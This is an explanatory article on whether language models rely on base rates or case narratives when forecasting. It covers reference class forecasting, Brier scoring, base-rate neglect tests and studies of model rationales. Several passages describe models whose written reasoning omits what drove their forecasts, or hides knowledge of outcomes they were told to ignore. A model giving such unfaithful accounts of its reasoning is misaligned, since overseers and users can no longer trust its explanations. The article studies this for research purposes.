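# Whether language models use base rates or inside-view narratives when forecasting

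## What are base rates, reference classes and the inside and outside views?

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and those cases are the reference class. A forecaster takes the outside view by treating the case at hand as one member of a reference class, and the inside view by reasoning from the particulars of the case and an account of how it will unfold. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in the 1970s, after finding that people rely on the particulars and give base rates too little weight. Language models, which people now ask for forecasts, learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habit.

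### A textbook that took eight years

The standard illustration comes from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, in which Kahneman recounts assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to design a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making and write its textbook. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long the finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry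 had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

The teams that Fox remembered form a reference class. Their 40% failure rate is a base rate, and the range of seven to ten years is the equivalent for a quantity. The private estimates came from the inside view. Fox's own estimate was about as optimistic as the rest, although he already knew the history of the other teams. A language model that has read about many late projects could likewise know the base rate and fail to use it.

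Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast a fluke, and one project could not prove much anyway. He argues more generally that a sensible reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside-view forecast is far off. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier and which it wrote when it was most committed. It could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed.

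*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains how small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People who picture a plan step by step tend to miss this, so they expect a project to take less time or money than similar projects have taken, an error known as the planning fallacy. The error also occurs in small projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites experiments in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions for finishing their honours theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted.

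### Pulling an estimate toward the average

In the same 1977 report, which reappeared as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction. They did not want experts to discard their intuitions, which they thought contained a good deal of useful information. They wanted experts to discount them by a suitable amount. The expert first picks a reference class, then estimates the average outcome in it and the spread. Next comes the intuitive guess about the case itself. The expert then judges how predictable such outcomes are, expressed as a correlation ρ between predictions and results, and finally moves the guess toward the class average:

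corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. He believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between his forecasts and actual sales. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If sales were wholly unpredictable, ρ would be zero and every book of this kind would get a forecast of 4,000, while with perfect foresight ρ would be one and his original forecast would stand.

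Forecasts of this kind will hardly ever predict an exceptional success, and an expert might object to that. Kahneman and Tversky accept the limitation, but answer that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. They also admit that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically. Its weak point in practice is probably the estimate of ρ, because people remember the times a strong first impression proved right and so overrate their own foresight.

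Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning tool, reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, recalls finding it in what he calls "a relatively obscure paper" by the two psychologists. The method has three steps, which Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out as follows:

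1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. For roads, the reference class contained 172 completed projects, and 80% of them had overrun their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overrun therefore adds 32%, so a £100 million motorway is budgeted at £132 million. A planner who accepts an even chance of overrun adds only 15%. Later that year, consultants applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoter had estimated the cost at £255 million plus an allowance of 25%, or about £320 million. The consultants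 calculated that the line would need £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

Flyvbjerg's method leaves less room for intuition than Kahneman and Tversky's did. Planners may add less to their estimates only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people behind the earlier projects. Flyvbjerg is strict because some promoters deliberately underestimate costs to win approval, and a correction based on actual outcomes counters deliberate underestimates as well as honest optimism.

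### Starting outside and adjusting for the case

The political scientist Philip Tetlock came to similar advice by studying forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people put probabilities on world events. He paid special attention to the most accurate forecasters, the "superforecasters". According to *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, published by Good Judgment, the company he co-founded, superforecasters habitually ask, "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" They ask this even about events that look unique, because they see uniqueness as a matter of degree.

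In a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner advise forecasters to start with the base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. To guess whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet, a forecaster would first look up the share of American households with a pet, about 62%, and only then move that number up or down based on what is known about the family. The blogger who quotes the passage thinks most people would forecast better if they gave up the news and relied on base rates alone. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, recommend balancing base rates with the details of the case. They describe how the economist Larry Summers doubled any time estimate a research assistant gave him and then moved it to the next larger unit, so that one hour became two days. They add that he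 would change the rule for an assistant who astonished him by delivering on time.

A 2019 forecasting tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) quotes one forecaster who took the inside view, reasoning that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another took the outside view, noting that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expect the forecaster who looks up past launches to do better over many questions, but they grant that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate than a crude reference class of dissimilar cases.

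For yes-or-no events, probability theory gives an exact rule for how far the details of a case should move a forecast from the base rate. If 10 of 100 projects succeed, the base rate is 10% and the odds of success are 1 to 9. Suppose that an experienced manager leads 6 of the 10 projects that succeed and 18 of the 90 that fail. Successful projects are then three times as likely as failed ones to have such a manager (60% versus 20%). The rule is to multiply the starting odds by this ratio, which gives 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%. A direct count gives the same answer, since 6 of the 24 projects with an experienced manager succeed.

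A forecaster who ignores the base rate notices only that the evidence favours success by three to one and says 75%, which would be right if half of all projects succeeded. This is base-rate neglect, which means giving a base rate less weight than probability theory requires, given the other evidence. A forecaster who stops at 10% also makes a mistake, by ignoring the evidence of the manager's experience. Using case details is an error only if the forecaster weights them wrongly, and sufficiently strong evidence should outweigh the base rate. If some feature of a project were 81 times as likely under success as under failure, the odds of success would become 9 to 1, or 90%. But a vivid detail can feel like evidence of that strength when it is not, and can even lead people into the conjunction fallacy, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

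### One case, many classes

All of this assumes that the forecaster has already chosen a reference class. But any case belongs to many classes with different rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo where 99% of the people present didn't pay to enter. Among the former Boy Scouts there, 10% didn't pay, and among the Canadians, 33% didn't. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo. The class that fits him best therefore has no other members from which to estimate a rate, and the wider classes give very different estimates.

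The same trade-off arises in less contrived cases. An insurer estimating the chance that a client will die within a year can look at people of similar age, weight and medical history, but nobody matches the client in every way. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting a new book's sales. Hard-cover novels are plentiful but too varied, and the new book may well sell outside the range of the author's earlier ones, so books on the same topic could be the best compromise. Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that changing the quantity being compared can help. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but easier to compare by percentage over budget.

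Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem also arises, in its own form, when a probability is interpreted as a personal degree of belief. Roth and Tolbert see more hope where someone makes many forecasts at once. If two statistical models fit the data equally well but often disagree, the cases on which they disagree form a reference class of their own. Outcomes in that class can show that at least one of the models is wrong, which is a check that a single forecast doesn't allow.

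A forecaster, human or machine, can also count the same fact twice when combining a base rate with details of the case. In the example of the 100 projects, a forecaster could narrow the class to projects with an experienced manager, where the base rate is already 25%. Multiplying the odds by three again because of the manager would give 50%, which is too high even though the base rate is accurate.

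### Scoring a forecast

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday, when it rains, and 30% on Tuesday, when it stays dry. The squared errors are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, and the score is their mean, 0.065. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

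Calibration is narrower and measures only how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The table uses the 100 projects to show how the two measures differ. It gives the forecasts of three people: one who knows only the base rate, one who correctly combines it with the manager's experience, and one who considers only the manager.

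| What the forecaster uses | Forecast with experienced manager | Forecast without | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Base rate and manager | 25% | 5% | 0.083 |
| Manager only | 75% | 33% | 0.203 |

Someone who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a promising project from a poor one. Adding the manager's experience makes that possible, but improves the score only slightly because the evidence is modest. Dropping the base rate more than doubles the error. On questions like these, following the blogger's advice to rely on base rates alone would worsen the score very little, though it would do so much more if the evidence about each project were stronger. A score of 0.090 sounds impressive but requires no knowledge of any individual project, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from using the base rate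 alone on the same questions.

There is some evidence that people can learn to do better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments. Looking for a comparison class was the first of ten items on the training's checklist, so the gain can't be attributed to base rates alone. Forecasters who reported using comparison classes more often also did better, but, as Karvetski and colleagues point out, this finding relies on people's later accounts of their own methods.

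### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model forecasts by generating text, a small piece at a time, in response to a question from a person or a program. The question usually comes with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. Many forecasting systems put a scaffold around the model, a program that runs searches and adds the results to the prompt. The model then typically writes out its reasoning, called the rationale, and ends with a probability. Since the same prompt can produce different text each time, the scaffold may run the model repeatedly and average the probabilities. It may also recalibrate them, which means adjusting them to better match observed frequencies. A base rate can come from the model's training text, a search result or an instruction in the prompt. It can also enter after the model has finished writing, if recalibration pulls forecasts toward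 the frequency of past outcomes.

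## How can one tell which of the two a model is using?

A model may cite a base rate and then give an unrelated probability, or give a probability close to the base rate without mentioning one. Researchers therefore collect three kinds of evidence. They code the model's written rationales for base-rate language. They change the base rate or a detail of the case and see whether the probability changes, which shows what it depends on. They also compare accuracy with and without reference-class information to see whether the information helps.

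### What rationales mention

The largest count of how people reason when forecasting comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check 55,463 rationales from the tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of them and statistical reasoning in 19%. A rationale counted as causal if the forecaster named at least one driver of the outcome and built it into the forecast, and as statistical if the forecaster reasoned from past occurrences or data, for instance by deriving a base rate from a comparison class.

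The 19% is a loose measure of base-rate use. It probably overstates how many forecasters wrote down a base rate, since it also covers other statistics and models. But it may miss forecasters who looked up a base rate without mentioning it, as half of the rationales were no longer than 35 words. The two patterns can occur together, so the 77% are not all pure inside-view forecasts. Analysing the current situation without reference to past cases, which is a separate pattern, was among the stronger signs of a poor forecaster. Causal reasoning was not associated with lower accuracy, which suggests that it does little harm when the forecaster also refers to past cases.

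The coding is imprecise. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate prompt instead of all sixty together, only 60% of its scores stayed the same. Comparing models with these human forecasters would require using the same coding set-up for both and adjusting for rationale length, because a longer rationale has more room to mention a base rate.

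Studies of model rationales have mostly not looked at whether the model used base rates or an inside-view narrative. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark of unresolved questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Sonnet 4 graded other models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on choice of sources, extraction of evidence, synthesis, the step from reasoning to probability, and recognition of uncertainty. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68, with the widest gap in synthesis. Human raters who scored 170 of the rationales differed from Claude's grades by 0.42 points on average, so the grades are reasonably reliable. But use of base rates is not one of the five criteria, and a well-argued narrative about the case at hand could score high on all of them.

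Many rationales in Prophet Arena also start from a number that is not a base rate. The models see current market prices, and some adjust the price for the news. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the market gave Madrid about a 74% chance. GPT-4o lowered this to 70% because of Madrid's line-up problems and new coach, while Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 79%, citing an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. This resembles Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust. But a market price already includes traders' views of the specific case, so a coder who counted every starting number as an outside view would count far too many.

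Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, coded 1,456 rationales that seven models wrote a day before matches at the 2026 football World Cup. Their nine categories include betting odds, recent form, injuries, team strength and unsupported claims, but again not base rates. Some base rates may fall under other labels. For example, a team's record in its last ten matches is "recent form", but it is also a frequency in a small reference class.

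Half of these rationales came from models with web access and half from models without it. With web access, the models mentioned recent form more often by 68 percentage points, odds by 60 and injuries by 53. Accuracy improved only slightly. The average score fell from 0.535 to 0.512 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score, where equal probabilities for win, draw and loss score 0.667. Schröder and colleagues caution that their labels record only what a rationale mentions, not which information influenced the forecast.

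### Whether the rationale explains the number

A language model's probability depends on the whole prompt and on everything it learned in training, and the rationale is only one of these influences. Models are also trained on many forecasts by people who cite base rates, so they can produce a similar argument however they arrived at the number. In some set-ups, such as LLM-SoccerArena, the visible explanation comes last. The response format puts the probabilities first and a "short reason" at the end, and the prompt instructs the model not to reveal its hidden reasoning. A base rate in that reason may be a justification generated after the answer, and a model that did use a base rate may omit it to keep the reason short.

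*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a test of whether a written explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the forecast. The researchers remove a real piece of evidence from the prompt, or insert a misleading one, and measure how much the stated probability changes. They also measure the change in the reading of a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is correct. When the stated probability changes a lot, a faithful explanation should change too, and one that doesn't mention the altered evidence has left out something that affected the forecast.

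The same method would work for base rates. If a rationale cites a 10% success rate, a researcher can delete that rate from the prompt and run the model again. An unchanged probability would suggest that the model had not used the rate, but would not prove it, because the model may have learned the rate in training or inferred it from the rest of the prompt. Replacing the rate with a different one is a better test, since the new number then conflicts with the answer the model would have given anyway.

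A reader can find the faulty step in a mathematical proof but can't check a forecast's reasoning in the same way because, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) notes, a forecast has no single correct line of reasoning to compare with. According to earlier research summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), how much a model's written reasoning determines its answer also varies substantially from task to task.

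A much more thorough rationale may not change the forecast. Yang and colleagues compared their ordinary prompt with one that required structured reasoning about sources, evidence and uncertainty. Brier scores did not change significantly for any of the twelve model versions they tested. They concluded that the longer prompt mainly produced a structured summary and did not improve the prediction.

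### Changing the base rate and watching the probability

An experiment can measure how much weight a model gives a base rate, as the example of the 100 projects shows. Suppose a prompt gives the 10% base rate and the evidence about the experienced manager, which together make 25% the correct answer. A second prompt raises the base rate to 50% and changes nothing else, so the correct answer becomes 75%. The odds of success have risen ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1.

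A model that answers 40% both times is not using the base rate, whatever its rationale contains. A model that goes from 25% to 50% has tripled the odds. The correct rise is ninefold, which is two triplings, so the model has given the change in the base rate half its proper weight. This comparison measures base-rate neglect without anyone having to interpret a rationale.

The experiment can also keep the base rate fixed and change a detail. Some change in the forecast is correct if the detail is real evidence, but any consistent change is an error if the detail has no bearing on the outcome, such as the manager's taste in music.

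These experiments show clearly whether a model uses a base rate given in the prompt, but not whether it would look for one on its own. A model's forecast might also move toward any percentage in the prompt, relevant or not. A good experiment would therefore include a version with a rate from an unrelated class, which should not change the forecast.

Accuracy comparisons come closer to what users care about, but they are easier to misread. If adding reference-class information doesn't change the score, the model may have ignored the information or already known it, or the reference class may have been a poor one. If the score improves, the information may only have lowered all the probabilities on a set of questions that mostly resolve No. Prompt experiments, which instruct a model to look for a reference class, have the same problem.

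### Why leaning toward No scores well

The fraction of questions in a test set that resolve Yes, its Yes share, has a strong effect on Brier scores. Let r be the Yes share, and suppose a forecaster gives the same probability c to every question. The Brier score is then

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = r(1 − r) + (c − r)²

The right-hand side shows that the score is lowest when c equals r. If 20% of the questions resolve Yes, a constant forecast of 20% scores 0.16, while a constant 50% scores 0.25. The forecast doesn't have to match the Yes share exactly, since a constant 10% or 30% would still score 0.17. A model that leans toward No can therefore appear to use base rates even if it hasn't considered any reference class.

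Tournament questions tend to resolve No because their writers set precise conditions and deadlines that many events fail to meet. A forecaster who knows this has a base rate of sorts for tournament questions, but it doesn't show which events will happen, and it depends on wording. If the writers had asked whether each event would fail to happen, most answers would be Yes, but the base rates of the events would be the same.

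Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, used this fact to test PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. Their questions came from an internal prediction market in which more than 2,000 Google employees traded a virtual currency. On the 78 events open on 1 August 2022, PaLM 2 with a basic prompt scored better than the market. The researchers then reversed every question, so that "Candidate A becomes president" turned into "Candidate A does not become president", and subtracted the new answers from 100%. A consistent forecaster would get its original probabilities back.

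| Forecast | Average probability of the event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Human prediction market | 33% | 0.133 |
| PaLM 2, original wording | 25% | 0.122 |
| PaLM 2, reversed wording, subtracted from 100% | 40% | 0.181 |

PaLM 2's average probability for an event and its average for the opposite added up to about 86%, not 100%, because it gave low probabilities to whatever the question described. Averaging its direct estimates for the original events with those implied by its answers about the opposites gives about 32%, almost the same as the market's average, so much of the model's apparent caution came from the wording of the questions.

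The lean can explain why PaLM 2 beat the market, but not all of its performance. The separate scores for events that did and did not happen imply that about a quarter resolved Yes, in which case the best constant forecast would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2 did much better than that with the original wording, so it must have had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it barely beat the constant with the reversed wording. The constant is a demanding benchmark, because nobody knows the Yes share until the questions have resolved.

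Pratt and colleagues also found that PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale first. On questions that mostly resolve "no", this alone would worsen its score. This may partly explain why none of their more elaborate prompts beat the basic one. A worse score for such a prompt therefore doesn't show that the model reasoned worse.

One proposed correction is to score the Yes events and the No events separately and average the two results. By this measure the market did best, at 0.175 against 0.196 for the basic prompt. A prompt that told the model to start from base rates did worst, at 0.254. However, the correction also penalises forecasters who use base rates properly. If events of some kind happen 20% of the time and nothing distinguishes one from another, 20% is the right forecast for each, but under equal weighting it scores 0.34, worse than the 0.25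 for always saying 50%. The base-rate prompt may therefore have scored poorly because the model leaned even further toward No, or because it found genuinely low base rates. Reversing the questions is the better check, because it doesn't penalise a low forecast that is consistent.

PaLM 2 is an old model, and later ones may not lean the same way. Yang and colleagues asked five newer models separately for the probability of Yes and the probability of No, then averaged the Yes estimate with the result of subtracting the No estimate from one. This improved calibration for four of the five models, which they took as a sign that models tend to be overconfident toward Yes. The size and direction of the lean probably have to be measured for each model and prompt.

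### When the model already knows the outcome

All of these tests assume that the model is forecasting rather than recalling the outcome. Researchers often use past events because they can score the answers at once, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. This problem, known as leakage, can make any forecasting method look good. For example, a model that has memorized an election result can discuss how often incumbents win and then give the actual winner a 97% probability. Leakage can also look like base-rate neglect, because if the model has memorized the answer, changing the base rate in the prompt won't change its probability.

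Telling a model to ignore information about later events does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* compared models given this instruction with models that lacked the information. The gap was largest for models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning showed the fewest traces of later information. Someone who read only that reasoning would have judged these models the most trustworthy. Limiting searches to old news articles does not solve the problem either, because it doesn't remove what the model has memorized.

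The reliability of models' memories also varies by model and topic. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 Kalshi events that had closed before October 2023. In economics and politics, GPT-5 was right about every event it reported recognising. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost all of their supposed memories of weather and politics were wrong. So leakage doesn't always raise accuracy, and a false memory could displace a good base rate.

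Researchers can avoid testing a model on outcomes it saw in training by using only events that resolve after its training data ends, but developers do not always publish that date. Pratt and colleagues learned PaLM 2's cutoff date from private correspondence with an engineer. Live tournaments record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so they don't depend on the cutoff date, but researchers must then wait for the events to resolve.

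Leakage can also affect the coding of human rationales, because the coding model's training data may reveal which forecasters turned out to be right. Karvetski and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on questions that resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The correlation between their overall rationale score and the accuracy of individual forecasts was 0.16, compared with 0.19 in the older tournament, so leakage can explain little of the original result.

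## Do models neglect base rates in textbook probability problems?

Textbook probability problems are the easiest place to look for base-rate neglect, because the question includes the base rate and researchers don't have to wait for an event to resolve. On the best-known problem of this kind, researchers classed every answer from three of four leading models from 2023 and 2024 as rational. Forecasting is harder because the question rarely includes a base rate.

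### Jack and the taxicabs

Kahneman and Tversky's lawyer-engineer problem, from 1973, describes a 45-year-old man called Jack. He is married with four children, conservative and careful. He has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Some participants learn that his description was drawn at random from descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and they estimate how likely he is to be an engineer. Other participants read the same description but learn that there are 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

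Neither version has a single correct answer, because people can reasonably disagree about how well the description fits each profession. But moving from 30 engineers to 70 should multiply the odds that Jack is an engineer by about 5.4, regardless of how well the description fits. If the description is L times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the odds are (30/70) × L with 30 engineers and (70/30) × L with 70. Dividing the second by the first cancels L and leaves 49/9, or about 5.4.

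Kahneman and Tversky found that people gave much the same answer in both versions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 2,058 American adults. Each person answered one version, then answered it again about four weeks later.

| Who answers | 30 engineers | 70 engineers | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first survey (mean) | 52.2% | 68.0% | 1.9 |
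| People, four weeks later (mean) | 52.4% | 70.7% | 2.2 |
| Someone who starts at 52.2% and applies the odds rule | 52.2% | 85.6% | 5.4 |
| Someone who ignores Jack's description | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

Toubia and colleagues count this as a failure to replicate the 1973 result, since the answers clearly differed between versions. But people still gave the base rate too little weight. Giving it half its proper weight would multiply the odds by 2.3, the square root of 5.4, and the averages fell slightly short of that both times.

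Averages can exaggerate the neglect. Suppose half the participants think the description is 20 times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the other half think it is three times as likely for a lawyer, and everyone applies the odds rule correctly. The mean answers would then be 51% and 71%, almost exactly what the survey found. It seems unlikely that people would disagree so sharply about a man who does carpentry and mathematical puzzles, so some of the neglect is probably real, but the size of the shortfall is less certain than the table suggests.

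The taxicab problem, also by Kahneman and Tversky, does have a single answer. A cab hits someone at night and drives off in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. Most people put the chance that the cab was Blue at around 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. Of the 29 cabs called Blue, only 12, or 41%, are Blue. This answer assumes that the two companies' cabs are equally likely to have such accidents; otherwise, the share of Blue cabs in the city would be the wrong base rate.

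### How models answer

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 the lawyer-engineer problem 100 times each. They put both versions of the problem in one prompt, one after the other, and told the model to treat them as completely separate. For each version, the model gave a probability, a confidence level and an explanation of fewer than 50 words. They classed each response as rational, human-like (wrong in the way most people are) or neither.

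GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave a rational response all 100 times. Claude 3 Opus never did, and gave 10 human-like responses and 90 that were neither rational nor human-like.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives no scoring rule for this item and the problem has no single right answer. A model that answered 30% and 70% would only be repeating the base rates, but it would still multiply the odds by exactly the right amount, as the last row of the table shows. If repeating the rates counted as rational, a model could get a perfect score while ignoring everything about Jack. Claude 3 Opus's 90 unclassified responses could be anything from bad arithmetic to a sensible use of the description. A better test would vary the description as well as the base rates, because a model that only repeats the base rate would give the same answer for a carpenter who likes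 mathematical puzzles as for a keen debater who quotes case law.

The prompt also made the task easier for the models than it was for people. The models saw both versions of the problem, which differed only in the base rate, side by side, whereas Toubia and colleagues' participants saw just one. But the models had to state the probability before the explanation, so they couldn't work out the answer in writing first.

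The lawyer-engineer problem was one of the study's ten questions about beliefs, which also covered sample size, coin tosses and overconfidence. Across all ten, the large newer models were about 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to respond rationally, and about 24 points more likely than smaller models of their own generation. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded rationally to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the rate of rational responses by only about 3 points.

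Toubia and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini each participant's answers to other parts of the survey and asked it to respond as that person would. These "digital twins" also gave different answers when the number of engineers changed, so they did not ignore the base rate completely. But the comparison tested only whether the answers differed, not whether they differed by enough. A model imitating a person may also reproduce human errors that it would otherwise avoid.

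*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Its main results pool base-rate problems with tests of anchoring, the sunk-cost fallacy and status quo bias. The researchers asked each question with and without a feature meant to trigger the error. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the trigger lowered answers by an average of 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. These average shifts are modest, but they could hide larger shifts that cancel out, and base-rate problems may behave differently from the rest. A prompt meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on the pooled questions by 4.4%. Accuracy here means agreement with the model's own answer to the version without the trigger, so a model could score well while being consistently wrong.

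Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce bias by altering the models' internal activity. They measured how that activity differed between a prompt that encouraged a bias and one that discouraged it, then subtracted the difference while the model was answering. For judgment errors, the prompt meant to encourage bias contained the claim that "prior examples of similar situations often provide reliable indicators of future performance", and the prompt meant to discourage it contained the opposite claim. But forecasters are supposed to look at similar past cases, which is called taking the outside view. The intervention cut the pooled bias score by 28%, though random alterations cut it almost as much. Even if the reduction is real, it doesn't show that the models used base rates better, and an intervention built on these prompts could make them use base rates less.

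### Reading the average off a chart

Bini and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to forecasting. They showed models a chart with 40 past values of a fluctuating quantity and asked for future values. Each value was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise that averaged zero, so the best forecast for the next step is ρ times the latest value. When ρ is below one, this forecast moves from the latest value toward the long-run average of zero, which is the same correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for book sales.

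If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10 for the next step and almost zero for five steps ahead. A forecaster who says 30 for the next step is treating ρ as 0.6, which gives the latest value too much weight and the long-run average too little. The researchers used this relationship to infer the ρ implicit in a model's forecasts and compared it with the true ρ. They tested six values of ρ between 0 and 1, with 100 random series for each.

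GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true ρ when forecasting one step ahead. Smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated it, as people do, especially when the true value was low. The large models also overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them the formula behind the series did not help, and it made their one-step forecasts worse. The same information did not affect human forecasts in the original experiment.

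A good score on one kind of problem doesn't guarantee a good score on another, even within the same study. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the problem about Jack correctly every time, but relied too little on the average when they had to infer it from data and forecast further ahead. Claude 3 Opus never gave a rational answer about Jack, yet did well at one-step forecasts.

### When the model supplies its own base rate

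The lawyer-engineer problem states the base rate, but Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked models to estimate it themselves, using a task that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. The researchers then tell it that one of the two recently performed surgery, and it revises its estimate. It also estimates what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. The researchers could apply the odds rule to the model's figures and compare the result with its revised estimate.

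GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each did this 420 times. Both came close to the calculated answers, as Cao and colleagues' participants had done. But in at least 99% of runs, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who has performed it must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. A model that ignored its own base rate would therefore score as well as one that used it perfectly.

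The test would have been informative if the figure for nurses had been slightly above zero. Suppose 40% of doctors and 2% of nurses perform surgery, and the woman has just performed one. An initial 50% chance that she was the doctor rises to 95%, while an initial 30% chance rises only to 90%. If no nurses perform surgery, both rise to 100%.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, it gave a revised estimate of 100% in all 210 runs. When those questions came last, its median revised estimate was 95%. Order also had a large effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people. Claude seems to have been more consistent with its own figures when it had already written them down. Forecasters using such a model might therefore ask for the base rate and the evidence before the final probability, although consistent figures can still be inaccurate.

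The study's title refers to another task, in which the models judged the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way. Cao and colleagues had found that people make the inference that a surgeon is more likely to be a man, yet condemn others who say so, often as sexist. The models did this more than people did. A model that criticizes people for using a base rate about men and women might leave it out of its own rationale while still letting it affect its probability estimate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models, and their successors may respond differently to both tasks.

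### Computing, recalling and noticing

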